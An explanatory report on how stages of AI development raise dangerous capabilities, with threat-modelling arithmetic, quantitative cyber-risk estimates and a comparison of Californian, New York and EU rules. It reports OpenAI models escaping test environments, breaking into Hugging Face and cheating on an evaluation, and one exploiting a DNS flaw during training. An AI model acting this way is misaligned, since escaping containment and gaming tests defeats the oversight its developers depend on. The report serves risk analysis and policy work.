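# How AI Development Can Raise Dangerous Capabilities, and When That Justifies Precautions

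## What does it mean for AI development to raise a dangerous capability?

A dangerous capability is a skill of an AI system that could enable mass harm, such as finding and exploiting software flaws or guiding laboratory work on pathogens. Such skills grow and spread through the ordinary steps of building and selling a model, the trained network at the core of products like ChatGPT. Laws, licences and companies' own published policies now put conditions on many of these steps, including training, modification, internal use and release. A step with such conditions is a regulated activity. A pathway is the chain of causes by which a regulated activity gives someone access to a greater dangerous capability. A material improvement is a gain in capability large enough to change the risk and so warrant a new assessment or safeguard.

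In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 series from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), Carter Musheno writes that a skill becomes dangerous when it weakens a real constraint on a plausible route to harm. He considers it more dangerous if it lets new people take that route or makes the harm faster, larger, more reliable or easier to hide. An impressive skill may leave other obstacles in place. Someone who learns about uranium enrichment from a model still needs centrifuges, just as a propagandist who uses one to write still needs an audience. The same model may therefore give little help to a novice but a good deal to a well-equipped laboratory. For this reason, assessors use threat models, which spell out who could cause a harm and by what steps.

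### From first training to other people's modifications

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google begin training a large language model with pre-training, the first and largest stage, in which the model learns to predict text or other data. The model's parameters, the numbers that store what it has learned, contain nothing useful at the start. By the end of pre-training, the model has broad skills in language and code that no engineer specified individually. Developers track progress by measuring the model's prediction error, often expressed as a score called perplexity. After pre-training, only the company's own researchers can use the model, and it is still awkward to use.

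Post-training covers all training of the same model after pre-training. It includes fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, chosen set of data) and reinforcement learning, or RL (training by trial and reward on tasks whose results can be scored). It teaches the model to follow instructions, reason at length, operate tools and decline certain requests. The gains can be large yet barely show up in perplexity, the earlier measure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that draws on TechCrunch. Advances in reasoning let OpenAI improve its models more often and "sometimes without major new training runs", according to its *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. A regulator who watched only for big pre-training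 runs would miss such improvements.

Hardly any more people use the model during post-training, but the model itself starts to act, because reinforcement learning tasks often have it run code. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI model in training exploited a flaw in the network's configuration of DNS, the system that translates web addresses, and gained limited internet access. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

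Testing a model doesn't change its parameters, but it does change what the developer knows and the equipment around the model. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes such an assessment as a procedure for finding out whether a model has capabilities that could increase risks to public safety and security. Testers have to give the model tools, time and good instructions to bring out its full ability, which is called elicitation, so a test can itself be hazardous. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cyber evaluation had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. According to OpenAI's preliminary account, as summarised by CSIS, the models obtained information there that helped them cheat on the evaluation. A month later, OpenAI reported a two-week pause in reinforcement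 learning (RL) training of its latest models intended for release, and acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow with the models' capability.

The next stage is internal deployment, when the company that built a model starts using it internally. Employees use the model for practical work and, at OpenAI, can connect it to the wider internet, Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure, which IT之家 reports as an increase in risk. The public has no access yet, but harm is already possible. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) lists misuse by insiders, theft, and harmful actions by autonomous systems. Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* relays an Axios report that some unreleased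 models are "far more capable" than those on sale, though outsiders cannot check this. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, warns that risks now emerge earlier, during development itself.

Releasing a model lets the public use it, not just the developer's workforce, even if the model itself stays the same. Users also avoid the cost of building one. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) put the cost of creating the most advanced models of the day at tens of millions of dollars and noted that running a finished model is vastly cheaper. Many more people can therefore misuse such a model than could build one.

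After a company releases an AI system, other people keep changing it. Customers fine-tune it on their own data. Programmers wrap it in a scaffold, which is software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated attempts. Users find better ways to prompt it. One early discovery was that simply asking a model to reason step by step markedly improves its performance. If the company has published open weights (parameters that anyone can download and run), outsiders can do all this without its knowledge. Anderljung and colleagues treat these changes as a source of jumps in capability that the original assessment did not cover.

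### Capability, propensity and access

The July break-in shows why it helps to distinguish what a system can do (its capability), what it tends to do (its propensity), and what it can reach and who can reach it (access). The OpenAI models could exploit a previously unknown vulnerability. They also sought help with cheating, which their operators had not intended, and they could reach the internet from the test environment. If any one of these had been missing, the episode would probably have ended before the break-in.

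One factor is often present without another. CSIS points out that a perfectly obedient model can help a malicious user do something terrible, while a disobedient one may lack the skill to do much damage. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI recognises this difference by having companies define their risk tiers by capabilities and permitting them to add propensities. Its wording is reproduced in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own. Companies consider access when they decide how much protection is enough. OpenAI divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a review at each stage of whether the protections suffice for the model's "capabilities and access".

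Capability is worth tracking first because it limits what a model can do. Even a model with every permission and the worst inclinations cannot exploit a flaw it cannot find. Capability also persists when permissions or behaviour change. A developer can quickly revoke a permission, and a user can sometimes talk a model out of its trained good behaviour, but neither removes a skill from the model's parameters. Capability is also what development most directly builds, so it is the natural place to look for the effect of a training run.

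Capability and access can't be separated perfectly, because a model with a search engine and a terminal can do things that the bare model cannot. OpenAI's highest rating for cyber skill, Critical, depends on what a model can do with such tools. On 1 September 2026, the company's model Astra became the first to receive that rating. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the rating means that "with the right tools and access" the model can, without human direction, find previously unknown flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them. A sensible convention is to count as capability whatever a model can do with the tools a determined user could plausibly give it, and to treat whether anyone gives it those tools as a matter of access.

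Refusals are where people most easily confuse the factors. Developers train models to decline harmful requests, and users get round the training with jailbreaks, which are prompts built to defeat it, or remove it by further fine-tuning. Strictly speaking a refusal is a propensity of the model. For the person at the keyboard it works as a lock on whatever skill lies behind it, and taking off a lock adds nothing to the room. The contents of the room have changed, though. In April 2025 OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, reported that even its most advanced models, with no safeguards in place, were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas like biology or cybersecurity. The first models it launched under that version, o3 and o4-mini, stayed below the lower of its two danger levels, High, in every category, by OpenAI's own assessment. On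 that evidence, somebody who stripped the refusals from such a model would have gained a more compliant assistant and little else. Strip them from a model at Astra's level and the same act could hand over a great deal. (Fine-tuning that removes refusals may also teach something new, if the data contain it, so a careful test has to measure the two effects separately.)

### The skills that companies track

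In December 2025, METR compared the published safety policies of twelve AI companies and found that the three most common threats were help with biological weapons, cyber attack, and automated AI research and development. Eleven of the twelve policies cover biological or chemical weapons. Eleven also cover cyber attack, if we include the policy of the Canadian company Cohere, which lists malware but has little focus on catastrophic harm. Only six cover automated AI research: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Microsoft and Amazon. These counts may change, because all twelve companies provide for updates to their policies.

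OpenAI is unusually explicit about how it decides which capabilities to list as dangerous. A capability must have an identifiable causal route to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI must also be able to measure the capability. The harm must be new compared with what people could do with the tools of 2021, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. Biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement meet these criteria. Nuclear and radiological weapons do not, and are in a second group for further study. OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European legal requirements, also covers harmful manipulation and loss of control.

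Automated AI research is dangerous mainly because it can speed up the development of other dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's marker for the extreme case is an improvement of a full model generation, such as from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months. At that pace, any skill in hacking or biology that comes with each generation would arrive five times as fast, leaving people a fifth of the time to test for it and build safeguards. OpenAI gives this as its reason for concern, and adds that oversight could also fail to protect human control of the AI system itself. The end point would be recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors that in turn build better ones. Business Standard notes that nobody has achieved this in fully autonomous form.

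### On purpose, by accident, or into new hands

Sometimes a developer deliberately trains a model for the capability. According to CSIS, in August 2026 researchers used genomic language models to generate thousands of candidate genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that kill bacteria. These models handle DNA sequences much as a chatbot handles words. The researchers synthesised and tested nearly 300 of the genomes and found 16 that worked. They relied on models fine-tuned for the task, expert staff, computational filtering and extensive laboratory screening. Bacteriophages do not infect people, and the purpose was legitimate. But the researchers were aiming for the ability to design a working viral genome, so an assessor would at least know to test for it.

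A dangerous skill can also be a side effect of training for something else. Companies train models heavily on code because programmers pay for help with it and because a computer can check whether a program runs. Models that read, write and debug software well are also better at finding its weak points, and they can work directly with the repositories, terminals and networks where attacks take place. CSIS gives this as the reason cyber skill has advanced faster than the other dangerous skills. Because a model can learn to hack without anyone planning it, testing for unplanned skills is more important here than in the genome case.

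In other cases, a model's capabilities stay the same but more people gain access to them. In February 2023, Meta announced its language model LLaMA and let researchers apply for the weights. Within a week, Anderljung and colleagues report, users had posted the weights on several websites in breach of the terms. The model itself had not improved, so a capability test would have given the same score before and after the leak. But anyone with a download link and suitable hardware could now run it outside Meta's conditions, which almost no one could do before.

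### Useful and dangerous at once

Precautions are hard to choose because dangerous capabilities come mostly from the same work that makes models useful. OpenAI describes each capability category it tracks as having both a benefit and a danger. Biology that leads to cures can also lower the barriers to weapons, and the security skills that protect systems can also be used to attack them. Anderljung and colleagues cite a case in which researchers asked a drug-discovery system for maximally toxic molecules and it produced over 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. Skills that could help attackers can also help defenders. AI systems in a competition run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, found 18 previously unknown flaws in real software and produced 11 patches, and Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events in hours after the July intrusion, according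 to CSIS.

A request also doesn't always reveal its purpose. Kumari observes in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that the same question about cybersecurity or biology can have a legitimate use and a harmful one. If a company trains a model to lose the skill, or to refuse every related question, defenders and medical researchers lose access to it too. A precaution on a development activity therefore nearly always sacrifices some legitimate uses, and justifying it takes more than the mere possibility of misuse.

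The best-known early argument for government intervention dates from 2023. Anderljung and colleagues, a group of two dozen authors from universities, research institutes and AI companies, based it on three problems. First, dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, because particular skills sometimes improve suddenly while overall performance improves smoothly (a claim already disputed at the time), and because nobody can test for every task. Second, misuse of a released model is hard to prevent, because users keep finding ways round safeguards and the harm in a request may depend on context that the developer never sees. Third, models spread through open release, imitation and theft, so one company's mistake soon puts a dangerous model in the hands of people whom no regulator can reach. They concluded that rules confined to sensitive uses, such as policing or power grids, would come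 too late, and that oversight had to cover development, release and later modifications. Their argument was about the next generation of models, and they judged that those in use in 2023 did not yet appear to have such severe capabilities.

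## How does a threat model trace the path from a development activity to harm?

Training can produce dangerous skills, but to know which training run to worry about, a company needs a threat model detailed enough to connect the run to an eventual harm. Threat modelling comes from computer security. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) recommended cataloguing the methods of hostile actors, as defenders of computer networks already do. Catalogues for AI at the time concentrated on attacks against AI systems, so the paper called for another covering attacks that use a model to harm others. It also acknowledged that the approach deals only with adversaries and so overlooks unintended harm.

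### Working backwards from the harm

A threat model starts with the harm and works backward to the development activity. One such harm is a ransomware attack, in which criminals copy and encrypt a company's files, then demand money.

1. Choose a harmful outcome, as narrowly as possible. Here it could be the yearly losses of small companies to ransomware.
2. Name the actor. A gang of ten experienced criminals with a million dollars can do things that a lone amateur can't.
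3. List the steps the actor has to complete, such as getting into the network, gaining wider permissions, copying and encrypting the files, and getting the victim to pay.
4. Find the step that now blocks the actor.
5. Ask which AI capability would get the actor past it. If gangs mostly fail to get in, the capability might be finding exploitable flaws in web applications.
6. Ask which development activity would supply that capability. It could be reinforcement learning on programming tasks, a better scaffold, or a release of weights that hands an existing skill to the gang.

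The choice of actor affects every later answer. Irregular's *Threat Models* (2024), a one-page matrix from a company that tests AI systems for security risks, sorts cyber threats by the attacker's expertise. A technical non-expert might become able to run a whole attack, a criminal organisation to reach well-defended targets, and a state to carry out a new form of attack. The matrix separates gains in expertise from gains in scale, and its last actor is the AI model itself.

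Analysts also disagree about what makes a step a bottleneck. In a 2025 study drawing on more than 12,000 real incidents, Rodriguez and colleagues counted any step that consumed at least a tenth of an attack's estimated resources, then measured how far AI reduced the resources needed. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) describe that study in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, but prefer to look for steps with a low probability of success. A step that always works but takes six months of expert labour is a bottleneck only by the first definition, yet an AI that did it in a day would let the same gang attack many more victims.

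### Meta's framework

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, whose second version dates from April 2026, follows much the same order. Meta's staff, with outside experts where appropriate, settle on catastrophic outcomes and write threat scenarios, which are causal routes that might be enough to bring an outcome about. They then identify the enabling capabilities a model would need. Meta's criteria for including an outcome resemble OpenAI's, though Meta asks for a causal route that it can simulate, and it judges novelty against what people can do today without general-purpose AI. Three of Meta's entries, in simplified form, look like this:

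| Outcome | Threat scenario | Example of an enabling capability |
|---|---|---|
| Automated discovery and exploitation of critical unknown flaws in popular software | AI cheaply finds and exploits flaws that would take a team of experts a month or more to find | Reliably finding and exploiting flaws in large, real code bases |
| Known medium-impact biological or chemical weapons come within reach of people with low or moderate skill | A small cell succeeds at complex laboratory work | Doctoral-level proficiency in the relevant speciality |
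| The developer can no longer evaluate safety before deployment | New capabilities emerge faster than the company can test for them | Completing an AI researcher's tasks autonomously |

The last row addresses the gap that Ee and colleagues noticed, because it describes a path to harm that needs no attacker. Meta treats the failure of a control mechanism, such as testing before deployment, as the outcome to prevent, because many paths to disaster involve the same few failures. It doesn't try to list the disasters that could follow if people lost control of an AI system.

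Meta aims its tests at bottlenecks. In the cyber domain, a model first attempts simple hacking puzzles. If its success rate stays below 75% in every category, even with ten tries at each puzzle, Meta rates it "moderate or lower" and stops there. A model that does better gets a provisional rating of High while it faces harder tests. One of these checks whether the model can automate any step that threat modelling has identified as a bottleneck for real attackers. Nuclear weapons are not on the main list for a similar reason, since the bottleneck is nuclear material, which no model can supply.

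The framework also links capability to development activity, though less fully. For internal use, Meta assesses the base model. For a product or API access, it adds tools and a scaffold. For an open-weights release, it also fine-tunes the model, because outsiders could fine-tune it too. The top rating, Critical, covers harm that could arise during development, such as when a model is being trained or engineers are building a scaffold around it.

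Much of Meta's threat modeling is still hard to check. Its main standard is whether a model could "substantially contribute" to a scenario, which Meta defines as being "a material factor" in the outcome, without giving a general numerical threshold. (The 2025 version set a much higher bar, requiring that the model "uniquely enable" the scenario.) Meta also withholds the detailed steps of its scenarios while it works out how to balance openness and security, so outsiders can't see which steps it considers bottlenecks or whether it chose the right ones.

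### The same model in different hands

CSIS uses a ladder leading up to a gate to represent how far an actor is from causing harm. The gate is the point where a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor, and its height represents how difficult the harm is to cause, not how severe it would be. The rungs are the actor's resources, including expertise, money, equipment, materials and access. AI can add rungs, but the actor gets through the gate only if every necessary rung is in place.

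Laboratory advice that does little for a novice may be all that a trained biologist with a working laboratory still needs. A state starts with even more, including its own specialists and industry, so it may gain little from general guidance but a great deal from help with one hard problem. CSIS cites David Allison and Stephen Herzog, who argued in 2025 that AI could lower the remaining knowledge barriers to nuclear weapons for states that already have scientists and a civilian nuclear industry.

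Two experiments that CSIS reports are consistent with this. In one, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. In the other, a laboratory trial with 153 participants, models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether people completed the multi-stage work. If novices are blocked by the hands-on work, even a much better protocol won't be enough for them to succeed. However, later models may help more, and a trial of that size could miss a modest effect.

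### Why the weakest step matters most

Suppose an attack has five steps, and an attacker has an 80% chance of success at each of four steps and a 10% chance at the fifth. If the steps are independent, meaning that success at one doesn't change the chance of success at another, the chance of completing the attack is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1, or about 4.1%.

| Change to the invented example | Chance that an attempt succeeds | Compared with the start |
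|---|---|---|
| None | 4.1% | 1 |
| Weak step rises from 0.1 to 0.2 | 8.2% | 2 times |
| Weak step rises from 0.1 to 0.5 | 20.5% | 5 times |
| One strong step rises from 0.8 to 1.0 | 5.1% | 1.25 times |
| All four strong steps rise to 1.0 | 10% | 2.4 times |

Because the rates multiply, improving one step multiplies the total by that step's new rate divided by its old one. Improving a step that already works 80% of the time can raise the total by a factor of at most 1.25, while improving the weak step can raise it by up to a factor of ten. So a gain of ten percentage points at the weak step does more than a gain of twenty points at a strong one. A developer could truthfully report a large improvement on a test of a strong step while attacks became hardly more likely to succeed.

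An improvement that is too small to matter at first can matter later, once another step improves. While the weak step stands at 0.1, making a strong step certain to succeed adds only one percentage point to the overall chance of success. Once another model has raised the weak step to 0.5, the same improvement adds five points, from 20.5% to 25.6%, so an assessor who dismissed it earlier would have to reassess it. Attackers can also gain without improving any step. Making five times as many attempts produces, on average, as many successes as raising the weak step from 0.1 to 0.5.

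The calculations so far assumed that the steps are independent, which is rarely realistic, because the same skill (or the same careless victim) helps at several steps. Suppose the average rates are the same as in the example, but one attacker in ten is an expert who succeeds at everything, while the other nine never get past the weak step. The true success rate is now 10%, more than twice the 4.1% we get by multiplying averages. Perfecting a strong step would not raise it, since everyone who passes the weak step already passes the rest. If AI helps the non-experts enough to bring the average at the weak step up to 0.5, overall success rises to about 25%. The weak step is still the bottleneck, but improving it multiplies the success rate by two and a half, rather than by five as in the simple calculation.

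A general-purpose model may also improve several steps at once. If every strong step in the original example rises to 0.9 and the weak one to 0.2, the probability of success more than triples, to 13.1%, though no single change would more than double it. A skill that looks harmless in its own test may therefore matter in combination with another, which is one reason Murray and colleagues want assessors to consider capabilities together.

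When steps depend on each other, the usual remedy is to estimate the probability that an attacker succeeds at each step given success at all the earlier ones. Multiplying these probabilities is always valid. In the example with the experts, if we start from the weak step, the rates are 0.1, 1, 1, 1 and 1, which gives the correct 10%.

### What happens with real estimates

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) tries this on nine kinds of cyber attack, from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states. It comes from SaferAI, the research organisation that also produced the methodology paper. For each kind of attack, the team multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage if it does. They take the steps of an attack from MITRE ATT&CK,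 a widely used catalogue that sorts attackers' methods into 14 groups called tactics.

Their baseline is a world where attackers get no significant help from AI. For ransomware against small companies, they assumed 10 gangs making 200 attempts each per year, with a 6.4% success rate and about $0.8 million of damage per success. That comes to about $102 million of damage a year.

Estimating what AI adds was harder. The team used two benchmarks: Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which contains 40 real software vulnerabilities. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. The team asked them to suppose that attackers had unrestricted access to an AI that could solve a given task and all the easier ones, and then to estimate each factor again. Each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value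 lay between those two. After a discussion led by experienced forecasters, they all estimated again.

One scenario required 50 such estimates from each expert, so the human panel covered only the ransomware attack on small companies. For the other eight scenarios, the team had Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five invented experts, and one human specialist checked the results for implausible values. The team also saved effort by not asking about steps that already succeed at least 85% of the time, because even a perfect AI could raise their success rate by a factor of no more than 1.18.

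To account for dependence between steps, the team asked for each step's probability given only that the previous step succeeded. This is exact only if the earlier steps provide no further information about the attacker's chances. Tying every estimate to the AI's benchmark score helps, because a more capable AI makes success more likely at several steps, but the score doesn't reflect differences among attackers or victims.

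In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI of October 2025 raised expected losses above the baseline. Depending on the scenario, this was mainly because AI brought in more attackers, made each attempt more likely to succeed, or made each attempt more damaging. Expected losses fell in the other two scenarios, ransomware against large companies and top-level espionage. The simulated experts thought that the tools available at the time would hinder these attackers. They also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had, which lowers the average for purely statistical reasons, so the two decreases are not reliable evidence about AI's effect.

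For ransomware against small companies, the simulated experts' estimates give a most likely loss of $103 million a year with the AI of October 2025. The 5th percentile is $8.8 million and the 95th is $1.75 billion, about 200 times as much. With an AI that could solve every task in both benchmarks, the most likely loss is $196 million and the range runs from $30 million to $2.9 billion. The $103 million can't be compared with the baseline's $102 million to judge whether AI adds to losses, because the first is the peak of a lopsided distribution and the second is a product of best guesses. The team instead measures uplift by comparing averages, which the long upper tail pulls upwards. The human panel expected much larger increases, in places by more than a factor of ten.

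The ransomware model also shows a limit of bottleneck analysis, because the weakest step in a chain may be one that AI hardly affects. With AI assistance, the step least likely to succeed was the last, getting the victim to pay. The simulated experts estimated its chance of success at about 34% with current AI and 30% with the stronger system, close to the 30% that the team had assumed without AI. To raise the risk much, a capability gain has to improve a step that is both weak and open to improvement by AI.

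### Are the numbers worth having?

These estimates can be criticised as guesses presented with false precision, and much in the cyber paper supports that criticism. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that no objective data connect a benchmark score with any of the factors in their models. One expert gave a figure three times lower than the baseline, apparently having ignored it, and another gave the same answer for easy and hard tasks. To estimate whether victims would pay, the team used Cybench, though they admit its cryptography puzzles have little to do with negotiation. The baseline is uncertain too, since published figures for the average ransom differ by about a factor of four. The models also leave out new defences and entirely new kinds of attack. The team advises against using the exact numbers for decisions.

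Murray and colleagues defend their use of numbers by arguing that prose is harder to correct. A predicted tenfold increase in cyber damage is easier to refute than a claim that AI will "significantly" increase it, which fits almost any evidence. Someone who thinks there are 50 ransomware gangs rather than 10 can change the number and see the baseline loss rise to about $510 million. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), a companion paper, recommends updating the numbers with Bayesian methods, which treat an expert's probability as a degree of belief to be revised as evidence arrives, such as a new model evaluation.

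The defence is convincing on exposing assumptions but less so on testing them. In one industry survey that the team used, the average ransom payment fell from $2 million to $1 million in a single year. With swings that large, nobody could confirm or refute a predicted 30% rise from AI. Only predictions of very large effects can be tested this way, and better security could hide even those effects. A regulator who wrote one of these dollar totals into a rule would be relying on a figure that no one knows how to check.

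The exercise is good at locating disagreement. The simulated experts' estimates of the probability of success at each step were within 6% of the human panel's on average. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of gangs and the damage per attack, differed more and were sometimes as much as 70% lower. For this scenario, then, the bigger uncertainty is about how many people will take up AI-assisted crime, how often they will attack and how much each attack will cost. Better data on criminals' behaviour might settle those questions, but another hacking benchmark would not.

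These models also leave out the sixth step of the method. They start from a benchmark score and assume that attackers have full access to the AI, but don't cover which training run, scaffold or leak led to that score or access. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop paper, summarises research that attributes slow progress mainly to fragmentation, because capability benchmarks, safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe) and partial quantitative studies have developed separately. To use SaferAI's method to decide about a training run, a developer would also have to estimate how far the run will raise the score and how likely attackers are to get hold of the resulting AI.

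## Which activities do the rules cover, and how large an improvement counts?

To apply such a risk model to its next training run, a company would have to predict how much the run will help attackers. Lawmakers have instead tied companies' duties mostly to facts that are fairly easy to check, such as the computing power that went into a model, the company's revenue, and whether outsiders can use the model. These facts are only loosely connected with danger. The hardest cases are those where a dangerous capability increases while these facts stay the same.

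### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies to developers of frontier models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The count includes pre-training and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications". A model that uses 8×10²⁵ operations in pre-training and 3×10²⁵ in reinforcement learning therefore exceeds the threshold, although neither stage would alone.

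SB 53 covers catastrophic risk from developing, storing, using or deploying a frontier model. Storage matters because thieves can steal weights from a server. There must be a "foreseeable and material" risk that the model will "materially contribute" to an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than a billion dollars of damage. Only three kinds of incident count: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyber attack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight; and a model's escape from the control of its developer or user. Read literally, this excludes attacks by a ransomware gang that closely supervises its AI, however much the AI helps.

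The duties depend on the activity. Nobody needs permission to start a training run. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model, which means making the model available to third parties. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework, comply with it, and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk in each transparency report. The framework must explain how the developer reviews its safeguards before using a model extensively in-house. These large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

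SB 53 requires a new transparency report when a model is "substantially modified", but it defines neither that phrase nor "material". A large developer must explain in its framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial, so two companies could make the same change and only one would have to report it. The state can hold a company to its published criterion, but SB 53 doesn't require that criterion to be strict.

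New York's RAISE Act is now almost the same as California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025 and a replacement in March 2026, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the legal summary *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) set out the replacement in January. It copies California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, its definition of catastrophic risk and its undefined term "substantially modified". New York is stricter about reporting incidents. Developers have 72 hours to report one, compared with 15 days in California, and the 72 hours can start once they have good reason to believe that the incident happened.

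The earlier New York text was harsher in other ways. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the maximum penalty for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million. According to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, the original also covered certain models "with similar or equivalent capabilities" to a frontier model if their computing cost more than $5 million. That clause addressed distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on a larger one's outputs. The replacement omits it, so someone who cheaply copies much of a frontier model's skill may fall outside the law.

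### The European Union

The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold. Its strictest duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and it presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses such a risk. Providers of these models must evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights. A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that its model will cross the threshold, which can be before training begins.

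The Act doesn't specify how much someone must change a model before they take on a provider's duties. On this question, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set very different rules for the original developer and everyone else. Anything the original developer does to the model after the large pre-training run begins is part of the same model's life, and the developer must assess risks throughout that life, however small the improvement.

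Another company that modifies the model becomes a provider only if the change is significant. The European Commission's indicative criterion is that the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. If the modifier can neither find out nor estimate that figure, the cutoff is instead a third of the relevant legal threshold, which is about 3.3×10²⁴ operations for a model with systemic risk and 3.3×10²² for any other general-purpose model. The Commission reasons that a change this large would alter the risk in ways the original developer could not have foreseen. It acknowledges that few modifications meet the criterion today, and its *General FAQ* says modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances".

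The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the Act. Companies that sign the voluntary Code of Practice agree to run lighter tests at trigger points they choose, which can be based on time, training compute, stage of development, inference compute or user access. They also agree to update their risk report when they have reason to think a change has materially undermined its conclusions. Further post-training and new tools can count as such a change, as well as more pre-training.

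| Rule | Line for the strictest duties | Internal use | Change that brings a new duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | Regular summaries of risk assessments go to the state | Deploying a new or "substantially modified" model |
| New York, RAISE Act | Same | Same, on a schedule the state accepts | Same |
| EU, original developer | Presumption above 10²⁵ operations | Disputed in part | None needed, since assessment is continuous |
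| EU, another modifier | Same class as the original model | Disputed in part | A modification above a third of the original's compute |

### Does the AI Act reach a model that stays inside the company?

SB 53 explicitly mentions internal use. The AI Act is less direct, and lawyers disagree about how far its duties extend.

The narrow reading rests on the definitions. A provider is someone who places a model on the Union market, which means supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity. The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. On this view, a company that keeps its best model to itself and uses it for AI research has not supplied it to anyone.

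The guidelines offer some support for a broader reading. They count a model as placed on the market if, for example, it is used for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for third parties, or that affect the rights of people in the Union. A model that writes most of the code in a commercial product might well qualify. The Commission also counts a model's life from the start of pre-training, so the provider's duties may apply before launch.

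The Act's coverage then depends largely on the word "essential". Suppose a company uses an unreleased model to design next year's model and sells only the second one. The first model was useful to the product, but whether it was essential is debatable. The answer is also debatable if the company sells neither model. The pathway through automated AI research can run entirely inside one company, so a narrow reading would leave the largest gap in this part of the Act. California's quarterly summaries cover internal use more clearly, but they only inform the state about the risk and don't give it the power to approve the use.

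### A small modification with a large effect

Suppose a company trains a model with 3×10²⁵ operations and a second company modifies it with 10²³, about 0.3% of the original compute. The Commission's threshold of one third would be 10²⁵ operations, a hundred times more than the second company used. By that test, the second company is not a provider. The modification raises the model's total to 3.01×10²⁵ operations, still well below the California and New York threshold.

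The modification might improve the model as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would have. The modified model would then match one trained with 3×10²⁶ operations, three times the American threshold, but the improvement would not count under any rule based on training compute. If the first company had done the same work itself, it would have had to assess the result under its continuing European duties. The Commission could argue that the second company made a significant change, since the one-third test is only indicative, but the wording of its FAQ would make that position harder to defend.

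The factor of ten in this example is a compute-equivalent gain. To calculate one, a researcher first measures how a benchmark score rises with training compute in a family of similar models. If the original model used C₀ operations, and an unmodified model would need C₁ to match the enhanced model's score, the gain is C₁/C₀. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) cites research in which most of the enhancements studied had gains of more than five, so a factor of ten is plausible.

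Compute-equivalent gain is an attractive measure because it puts fine-tuning, tools and better prompts on one scale, in the unit that the laws already use. But the number depends heavily on the benchmark. An enhancement that adds 20 points has a gain of 10 if tenfold compute normally adds 20 points, but a gain of 10,000 if tenfold compute adds only 5, because matching it would take four tenfold increases. Researchers who have no model large enough to reach the enhanced score must also extrapolate from smaller models. And an enhancement with a gain of 10 on hacking puzzles may bring no improvement in biology, so the modified model in the example matches the larger one only on the tasks tested.

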